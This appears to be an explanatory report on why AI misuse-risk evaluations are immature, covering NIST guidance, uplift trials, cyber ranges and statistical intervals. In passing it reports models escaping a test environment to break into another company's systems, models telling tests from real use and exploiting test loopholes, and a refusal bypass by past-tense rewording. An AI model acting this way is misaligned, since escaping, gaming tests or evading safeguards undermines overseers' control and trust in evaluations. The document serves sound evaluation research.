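# The immaturity of AI misuse-risk measurement and how to qualify evaluation results

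## What misuse-risk evaluations are and what they are used for

A misuse-risk evaluation tests whether an AI model could help people do deliberate harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and several governments have set up institutes that run their own. They worry most about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but the field also covers abuses that already happen, such as fraud and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The tests focus on foundation models, which are large systems trained on such a broad range of data that a single model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Testing is necessary because a developer may not know beforehand whether a model with such broad abilities can also help with harmful tasks it was never meant to do.

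Misuse-risk testing is new, and so is the advice on how to do it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises evaluators to allow for the immaturity of some of their methods. How they should do this depends on what the tests are for and how people reason from the results.

### The basic terms

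*Misuse risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm from people deliberately using an AI model to do damage. For email fraud, it combines how likely fraudsters are to have a chatbot write messages in a bank's name with how much their victims lose. Misuse risk excludes accidents, such as a chatbot quoting a customer the wrong interest rate, even if the error costs her money.

Fraudsters wrote such messages long before chatbots existed. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing tools. If a gang can fool as many customers by copying last year's emails from the internet as by using the model, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, even if it writes well.

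An evaluator needs a *threat profile*, a description of who might misuse a model, for which tasks, how, and with what harm. For example, a lone fraudster who speaks no Italian has the model write to Italian pensioners posing as their bank, collects their passwords and empties their accounts. "Criminals could use AI for fraud" is too vague to test. The same ability can appear in several threat profiles, as NIST points out, because a criminal gang and a government would do different things with a model that finds flaws in software.

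Evaluators may not defraud real pensioners to test a model, so they usually use a *proxy task*, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the harmful one. For example, volunteers who have agreed to the experiment might receive the model's fake bank message among their ordinary mail. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance when they have the model, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search. If people with a search engine fool 5 volunteers in 100, and people who also have the model fool 8, the uplift is three percentage points. The uplift would probably be larger against a baseline of people with no internet access, so an uplift figure means very little without its baseline.

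A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to make misuse harder, such as a filter that detects a request for a fake bank message and blocks the answer. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises to take further precautions. For example, a developer might promise to restrict a model to customers who have proved their identity once its messages fool as many volunteers as a professional fraudster's do. A *system card*, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

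### The main kinds of test

In the simplest test, the evaluator asks the model questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right. A computer can run and score the test unattended, so it takes few resources. NIST suggests that evaluators start with tests like this and move on to more precise ones that take more resources if the results are unclear or alarming.

Other tests give the model a task in a computer environment with a command line, a text editor and perhaps a network. The evaluator then checks whether the model achieved a particular result. A common cybersecurity version is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

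In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. A biosecurity expert may ask the model questions that a would-be poisoner might ask and grade the answers against a rubric, which gives some evidence of what the model can do. A security team may instead try to persuade the model to answer requests it normally refuses, which tests how well the safeguards work.

Uplift studies are trials with human participants that compare how well people do a task with the model and without it. These trials are expensive. NIST's reason for running them is that many tasks do not divide neatly between the person and the model, so only their combined performance is directly meaningful. In the laboratory version, novices ask the model for help with a procedure at the bench, and researchers measure success by whether the procedure works.

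After release, developers monitor what people ask of the model for signs of misuse. Automatic detectors flag suspicious cases, which human reviewers then examine. This lets developers observe actual offenders instead of stand-ins, though by then the harm may already have happened.

### Who uses the results

Developers use misuse-risk evaluations to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. NIST advises developers who cannot adequately manage the risk to consider changing or delaying the release. The decision is hardest to undo for open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, because the developer has little power to withdraw the files once others have copies.

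Government institutes test models for national security risks. In the United States, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does this work. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. In 2026 it assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to NIST, and agreed to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI.

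Regulators mostly get evaluation results second-hand. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and officials then judge compliance largely from what the developers report.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

All these users want to know about risk, but a test before release yields only a score. To draw a conclusion about risk from that score, an evaluator has to make three inferences: from the score to the model's ability, from that ability to the help it would give a particular actor, and from that help to an added risk of harm.

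For example, a model might solve 14 of 20 capture-the-flag exercises (the numbers are invented). The evaluator uses these exercises only as a sample, to learn whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in similar software. The score may overstate the model's ability if its training data included published solutions, or understate it if the evaluator gave the model poor tools or too little time. To guard against both errors, NIST advises keeping test material out of the training data, measuring any overlap, and using prompts, software and further training to raise the model's performance as high as possible.

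Suppose the actor in the threat profile is a small extortion gang that writes persuasive emails, has no programmer, and wants to lock up dental practices' patient records until the dentists pay. Besides breaking into a machine, the gang must choose its targets, find the records once it is inside, encrypt them, and collect the money without being caught. A model that is excellent at the break-in may be no use for collecting the money. The gang can also get free programs that scan for old, well-known flaws, and a dentist's neglected server may have many of those. A trial could measure how much the model helps with the break-in. For example, if testers with the gang's skills and usual tools get into 20% of a set of mock dental offices, and similar testers who also have the model get into 30%, the uplift is ten percentage points.

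What remains is the step from help to harm. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size, so a rough estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and by the loss from each success. If gangs of this sort make 100 attempts a year and a successful one costs a practice $50,000, then:

- without the model, the expected loss is 100 × 0.20 × $50,000 = $1.0 million a year;
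- with the model, it is 100 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $1.5 million a year.

The marginal risk comes to $0.5 million a year. But if the model makes the work so easy that the gangs try twice as often, the expected loss is 200 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $3.0 million. The marginal risk is then $2.0 million, four times the earlier figure, though neither the exercise score nor the uplift has changed. The trial could not have shown how many more attempts there would be. The estimate would also change if more dentists kept good backups, or if the developer's safeguards stopped the gangs from getting help. NIST makes the general point in its introduction that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone".

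*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the same reasoning with a ladder and a gate. The harmful outcome lies behind the gate, and an actor climbs towards the gate on rungs such as money, expertise, materials and access. A model can supply some missing rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same model can get the laboratory through the gate and leave the novice near the ground. The image is a good guide to inferring from a model's ability how much it helps an actor. It is less useful for inferring harm from that help, because the gate's height represents difficulty rather than damage, and the image doesn't show how many people are climbing.

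How much has to be inferred from evaluation results varies by field. Cyberattacks take place largely on computers, where a model can act on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence of ability than any exercise score, because the models broke into a real company's working infrastructure, but it is weaker evidence about misuse, because no criminal was directing them.

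In biology, evaluation scores are less closely tied to actual harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The results are compatible because a written protocol still has to be carried out in the laboratory, but someone who had seen only the protocol study might well have expected a different result from the trial.

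### The NIST guidance and its status

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, wrote NIST's draft guide, AI 800-1, after President Biden called for such guidelines in Executive Order 14110. The first draft came out in July 2024, and a national security memorandum repeated the call that October. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and the second draft, released in January 2025, added appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

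The guide is mainly for companies that build foundation models because, in NIST's view, they know the most about how a model was developed and can act earliest. It also has shorter advice for others, including cloud providers, app stores and outside evaluators. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST accepts that developers may meet the same objectives in other ways.

The seven objectives run from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. Objective 4 is to measure the risk, which includes evaluating, before release, what the model can do on relevant tasks (Practice 4.1). Under Recommendation 7 of that practice, evaluators should "account for the relative immaturity of some measurement approaches", consider misuse risk in that light, and update their evaluations as the science advances.

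The two-sentence recommendation does not specify which approaches are immature or how much allowance to make for them, so an evaluator could claim to follow it by adding a one-line caveat to a report or by redoing half the tests. Other parts of Practice 4.1 are somewhat more specific. They recommend that evaluators account for any gap between their own resources and a real attacker's, compare test results with what people have actually done with similar models already in use, and record how the tested tasks relate to the misuse they fear, including the uncertainties. Still, NIST describes the whole approach as "nascent" and says the unsettled questions include how to evaluate abilities, measure misuse risk accurately and monitor real misuse.

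NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's public tracker of technology policy, lists the close of the consultation on 15 March 2025 as the last event. In late November 2026, the most recent item about AI 800-1 on NIST's news list was still the second draft.

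In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, but he kept the evaluation of commercial AI systems among the center's tasks. The present name reflects an executive order under which federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the trade news site ExecutiveGov explains in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

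NIST has continued its work on measurement in other documents. In January 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". On 24 November 2026, nearly two years after advising evaluators to allow for immature methods, it asked for public comment on a further draft, on how to measure uplift, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

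## What makes a measurement method immature, and why these are

NIST does not specify which methods it considers immature, so an evaluator needs some way to tell. A good starting point is a mature method, such as the breath test police use to estimate the alcohol in a driver's blood. The law defines the quantity being measured, and officers follow a written procedure. Two officers using different devices get nearly the same reading, and the manufacturer can state how far a reading is likely to be off. Researchers have also compared breath readings with blood samples from the same people.

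From this example one can draw five tests for any measurement method:

1. Evaluators have defined the *construct*, the ability or quantity they want to measure.
2. Separate teams that measure the same thing get the same result.
3. Evaluators know how large the error usually is.
4. Somebody has checked the results against real outcomes.
5. Evaluators agree on a protocol, a written procedure for running and scoring the test.

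A method is *mature* when people have established its validity, repeatability and typical error through checks outside the test itself. A method is immature to the extent that it fails the five tests.

A badly defined construct can make a weakness look like a strength. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government institutes tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One model passed the tests on private data about eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The testers found that it was no more cautious in Farsi but was worse at operating the tools. It often failed to finish a harmful action that it had started, and the tests counted this as a pass. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more competent in it.

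Error can also differ sharply between settings. The institutes had AI models grade the agents' behaviour and compared the results with human grades. One grading model disagreed with the humans on 14% of the fraud tasks in French and on 44% in Hindi. An evaluator who had checked only the French grades would have trusted the Hindi ones far too much.

### What immaturity is not

An immature method is a harder problem than a small sample, which more money can fix, though people often confuse the two. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, two models attempted each capture-the-flag task up to ten times. The uncertainty in their success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The choice of task set mattered far more. One of the models solved 67.5% of the tasks in the InterCode CTF set and 10.5% of those in the Cybench set. More attempts would have made both figures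 more precise, but would not have shown which set is more like a real attack.

"Immature" describes the evidence, not the level of risk, and the error may go either way. NIST warns that inexpensive early tests may suggest a dangerous ability that stricter and more realistic tests do not confirm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns of the opposite error. It finds that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The poor quality of the tests is therefore no better a reason to think the danger is probably small than to think it is probably large.

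Secrecy is also separate from immaturity. An army can weigh a warhead precisely and classify the result, and a public question set may measure the wrong thing. But secrecy slows a method's development because other teams cannot repeat a test they have not seen.

### Why the methods are immature

The most basic obstacle to measuring misuse risk is that evaluators cannot perform the act they are worried about, a problem common to several of the seven challenges NIST lists in managing this risk. Performing the act might require them to make a volatile substance, create sexual images of a real person without her consent, or hurt somebody. They use proxy tasks instead, and then have to argue that the proxy resembles the harm. The imitation can also affect the result. In the part of the joint exercise that covered fraud and private data, every tool was simulated. This made the test ethical, but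 some agents' answers contained signs that the model had noticed the simulation, which may have changed its behaviour.

NIST's list omits a cause that matters at least as much. The worst outcomes are rare, so evaluators have almost nothing to check their results against. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts a year with the actual weather. If the true chance of a biological attack with AI help were 1% a year, an evaluator would wait a century on average for a single case. Data on more common harms are also limited. Bengio and colleagues find that individual cases of scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images made with AI are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

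Evaluators also find attackers hard to imitate because they may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or unusual skills. Even a good imitation covers only part of the problem, since the model may help with only a few steps of an attack. NIST adds that existing defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, may affect whether an attack succeeds much more than the model does.

For biological and chemical weapons, few people know enough to write or grade a realistic test, and they may have to keep much of what they know secret. This makes the tests hard to repeat independently, because a second team needs its own experts as well as access to the model. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned in early 2025 that outside evaluators already had trouble getting access and that tighter security would make access harder.

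A breath test measures one substance, but a foundation model has many abilities, and neither the amount of training data nor the computing power behind the model predicts them precisely. Performance on one task may also be poor evidence about another that looks similar. Safeguards have to handle similar variety because an attacker can word a harmful request in countless ways. Researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues got past a model's refusal training just by putting the request in the past tense.

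Models also change faster than anyone can validate a test. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out, leading models solved less than 2% of it. By early 2025 OpenAI was reporting 25% for its model o3. Open Philanthropy, which gives these figures, notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, used much more computing power and had access to the set, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump came from greater ability. It also found that some tests relevant to catastrophic risk were already close to saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If evaluators spend a year checking a test against outcomes, newer models may have replaced the ones they studied by the time they finish.

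### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the finding that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. They call research on measuring AI's abilities and effects "immature and fragmented" and trace the gap to three weaknesses.

Many tests have poor *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to Open Philanthropy, a model that scores high should perform well in the real world, and one that scores low should perform poorly. Multiple-choice questions often don't meet this standard, because a model can find the right answer by a shortcut, such as a pattern in the wording of the options.

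Even a good score may not carry over to actual use. In one experiment in the review, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The experiment concerns accidents rather than misuse, but misuse evaluations commonly use the same kind of test.

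The remaining weakness is that testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail. Writing each question more carefully does not solve this, because some failures would only appear in response to questions nobody thought to ask.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, discussed priorities for safety research. The document states that current measurements of AI risk generally lack "standardisation, repeatability, and precision", and that the less precise the measurement, the larger the safety margin a developer needs.

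The two reviews agree, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and helped plan the other, and the Singapore document builds on the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their shared conclusion is more credible because developers and government testers took part in both, and they had little reason to understate the quality of their own methods.

### Four methods compared

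The results of the five tests vary by type of evaluation. The ratings in the table are an interpretation of the evidence, not an official scale.

| | Question sets | Agent tasks in cybersecurity | Human uplift trials | Tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the construct defined? | Partly. The subject is clear, but a model can earn marks through shortcuts. | Largely. The model either reaches the goal or fails, though a real attack has more stages. | Largely. Uplift is a difference in performance against a stated baseline. | Partly. A refusal is easy to define, but adequate protection is not. |
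| Do separate teams get the same result? | Partly. Anyone can rerun a public set, but set-up and scoring vary. | Partly. Institutes have shared joint tests but mostly divided the work. | Unknown. Trials are expensive and test different tasks. | Doubtful. A small change of wording can reverse a result. |
| Do evaluators know the error? | Partly. They can calculate the effect of having few questions, but not of shortcuts. | Partly. They have measured the spread between attempts, but scores depend heavily on the set of tasks. | Partly. Random assignment gives an estimate for the participants, not for real attackers. | No. Testers cannot count the attacks they did not think of. |
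| Has anyone checked results against real outcomes? | Poorly. Models with similar scores have behaved very differently in use. | Barely. Real cases exist, but systematic records do not. | Barely. Trials stop before any harm occurs. | Barely. Patchy incident reports give little to compare with. |
| Is there an agreed protocol? | In draft, as NIST AI 800-2. | Emerging from joint exercises. | In draft. NIST asked for comments in November 2026. | No. The methods are still nascent. |

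Cybersecurity tasks are the best measured because a computer can check whether the model broke in. But Open Philanthropy points out that Cybench measures only a precursor of the most dangerous ability, which is discovering valuable flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The funder wants tests that cover an entire attack and compare the result with what particular kinds of attacker can do.

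Uplift trials have the clearest construct because they directly measure how much a model helps a person. Their weakness is that few have been run. The protocol-writing study and the laboratory trial that CSIS cites set people different tasks, so neither replicates the other. Song and colleagues compare the method to clinical drug trials, which start small under tight control and then expand to ordinary conditions. For misuse, though, the later stages would have to involve real attackers, and no ethics committee would approve that.

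Tests of safeguards are the least established. According to NIST, few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. A tester can show that a safeguard fails by finding one request that gets through, but if she finds none, she has learned only that her own attempts failed.

### Signs that the field is maturing

Evaluators have made most progress on shared procedures. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The European Union, China and the G7 group of large economies also produced codes, frameworks or reporting schemes. Bengio and colleagues see this as a trend towards more standardised evaluation and reporting. The trend is only indirect evidence about measurement, because a company can follow an excellent procedure for acting on the results of poor tests. Their review also found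 little evidence of how well risk management works in practice.

The joint exercises are better evidence. The government institutes that run them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Eight countries and the European Commission took part in the third exercise, whose main purpose was to find problems in the method rather than to rank models. The organisers applied lessons from the second exercise, for example by using two grading models instead of one so they could compare them. Some results were reassuring. Seah and colleagues report that, in the main statistical analysis of the cybersecurity tasks, neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect on success. Two teams with slightly different set-ups might therefore get similar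 scores, provided they used the same tasks.

Nobody has yet shown that they would. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in its three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating results to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Although France and South Korea ran variations of their own in the third exercise, on the whole the members divided up a single measurement. That helps them agree on a protocol, but an error by the leading institute could pass into everyone's conclusions.

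### Persuasion as a hard case

Governments and developers worry that people will use AI for scams and covert political campaigns, which depend on persuasion. Persuasion is an awkward case for the definition, because the method of measuring it is old and well understood. Researchers can test how persuasive a model is by running an experiment that randomly assigns who talks to it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Software assigned them at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The researchers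 registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The AI models shifted opinion more than every group of humans did. Their lead was 8.2 percentage points over ordinary people, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 5.9 over professional canvassers. Over elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, it was 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The lead over debaters disappeared when the researchers gave the debaters further coaching and made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

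Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

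As a measurement of persuasion in text conversations, this work does well on the five tests. The construct is explicit, the researchers report an error range, the protocol is standard, and the donations and the follow-up provide a partial check against real behaviour. It is weakest on repetition because, although the results agree across experiments, one team ran them all. The team has published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis, but UK AI Security Institute policy keeps most of the transcripts private.

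These results are much weaker evidence about misuse. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, and the persuaders were arguing for ordinary policies or a well-known charity. A fraudster has to start a conversation with someone who didn't ask for one and get them to hand over a password. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. The real effect could also be larger than in the experiments, since someone might talk to a persuasive AI many times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

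Maturity therefore depends on the claim as well as the measurement method. The same experiment can be good evidence that a model out-argues debaters but poor evidence about how many votes it could change. Suppose a hypothetical covert campaign messages a million voters. It would get 10,000 full conversations if one voter in a hundred stayed for one, but only 100 if one in ten thousand did. The experiments provide no evidence about which rate is more realistic, because everyone in them had already agreed to talk.

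## What statistical error bars cover and what they leave out

The persuasion experiments gave the AI's lead over elite debaters with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate. The interval allows for *sampling error*, the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people, questions or runs. Evaluators understand this error better than any other because statisticians worked out the mathematics long before language models existed. Yet many evaluators report no interval, and others use a formula that fails on small tests.

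### The usual formula and where it fails

Suppose a model would break into a certain practice machine in 30% of an endless series of attempts. An evaluator who makes only ten attempts will probably see two, three or four successes, but could easily see one or five. The *standard error* measures how much such scores typically vary from one batch of attempts to the next. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, it is:

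SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts, it falls to about 1.4 points. Because n is under a square root, the evaluator needs four times as many attempts to halve the error.

She doesn't know the true rate, so she puts the observed rate into the formula and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval. If she repeated the test many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urges AI developers to report standard errors this way. It criticizes them for usually printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

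The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Ten results are too few to rely on that approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with success rates they had chosen, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time.

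The failure is obvious when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. One success in ten attempts gives an interval from −9% to 29%, though a success rate can't be negative. No successes in ten attempts gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed.

Better methods take no more effort. The *exact interval* works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. For three successes in ten, its lower end is the true rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval (a corrected version of the usual formula) or a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results.

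### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this attack as a chain of 32 steps, including reconnaissance, theft of login details and movement between machines. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

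In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. The success rate seemed to have doubled in a month.

| Successes in 10 runs | Interval from the usual formula | Exact 95% interval |
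|---|---|---|
| 3 (April version) | 2–58% | 7–65% |
| 6 (May version) | 30–90% | 26–88% |
| 0 (for comparison) | 0–0% | 0–31% |

The exact intervals for the two versions overlap heavily. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the versions differ, so it is better to test the difference directly with Fisher's exact test. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeeded would be equally likely. The April version gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of these, or 18.5%. Adding the equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.37. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so these runs alone do not establish an improvement.

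These results don't show that the versions are equal either. Fisher's test is conservative with so few runs, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, and the Bayesian calculation they recommend gives a probability of about 90% that the May version has the higher success rate. The May version also finished a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had failed. That comparison is weak too, because even if the April version had failed ten times, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.21. AISI treats the improvement as real, which is a sensible best guess. But AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

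Counting steps instead of runs only partly makes up for the shortage of runs, because a run that stalls early has little chance of completing the later steps. In April the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten runs, which gives 320 step results. The margin of error on that average is somewhere between about 5 percentage points, if all 320 results were independent, and 29 points, if all the steps in a run succeeded or failed together and there were really only ten results.

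Statisticians call such groups of related results *clusters*, and question sets have them too. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from the usual formula's 0.44 points to 1.34. Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller's correction needs a reasonable number of clusters, though, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals for small tests.

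### What ten failures or twelve successes exclude

A model that fails all ten runs of a test might still succeed fairly often. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The exact 95% confidence interval excludes only rates above about 31%. To bring that limit below 1%, an evaluator would need nearly 370 runs without a success.

The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on AISI's hardest network so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The exact confidence intervals for their success rates start at 74% and 72%, so these results don't show that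 either model would almost always succeed.

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is so large that the small number of runs matters much less than it does for the two versions of Mythos Preview. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's test against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of about 0.002.

More runs would also be affordable, at least for a government. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $429 each, 50 runs would cost about $21,000, though each would take almost two days.

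### These questions or questions like them

These intervals all concern success on one network. Assessing misuse risk requires knowing how a model performs on many networks, including ones AISI has never built. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and *generalised accuracy* is its performance on the wider class of similar questions.

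Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy need different intervals. Suppose a model answers the same 70 of 100 chemistry questions correctly in every run. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty, because repeating the test would change nothing. But it might correctly answer 62 or 77 of a fresh set of 100 similar questions. The 95% interval for its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar questions in general, is about 61–79%, and only more questions can narrow it.

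The second model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. After one run, its benchmark accuracy is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Running each question ten times would cut the uncertainty to about 3 points, for both its benchmark accuracy and its generalised accuracy, because all questions are equally hard for it.

Most models fall between these extremes. Miller writes the uncertainty, measured as the square of the standard error, as:

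SE² = (variation between questions + variation between runs ÷ K) / n

n is the number of questions, and K is the number of times the model answers each one. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once halves the total, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. This would explain why the uncertainty in the government institutes' joint exercise levelled off after about five attempts.

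The difference between the two chemistry models also matters for misuse. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an average score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Someone misusing the models who can retry and recognise a right answer would eventually get all 100 right answers from the second model, but never more than 70 from the first.

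### How NIST separates difficulty from luck

To estimate both kinds of variation at once, NIST proposes a *generalised linear mixed model*, a technique that other sciences use routinely. In its simplest form, the equation is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that an AI model answers a question correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method is called "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed number and each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution, usually a bell curve.

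The evaluator has several AI models answer all the questions, preferably more than once. A question that nearly all of them miss gets a high difficulty score, and a model that does well on difficult questions gets a high ability score. If a model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly and does so in seven of ten runs, the equation treats the three failures as run-to-run variation and leaves the question's difficulty unchanged. To get the generalised accuracy, the evaluator then averages the model's predicted chance of success over the whole range of difficulties, including those that no question in the test has.

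In the NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tried this on 22 leading models and three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For generalised accuracy, a simple average with the usual formula gave the widest intervals, repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, an evaluator could say that one model did better on the test, but not that it is better at such questions in general.

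The mixed model also provided information about the tests themselves. AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about faulty logic. Their results varied less between runs on the tables task than on the logic task, but more between questions. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Misuse testing may have the same problem, because experts often decide which questions would be hard for a novice or a machine.

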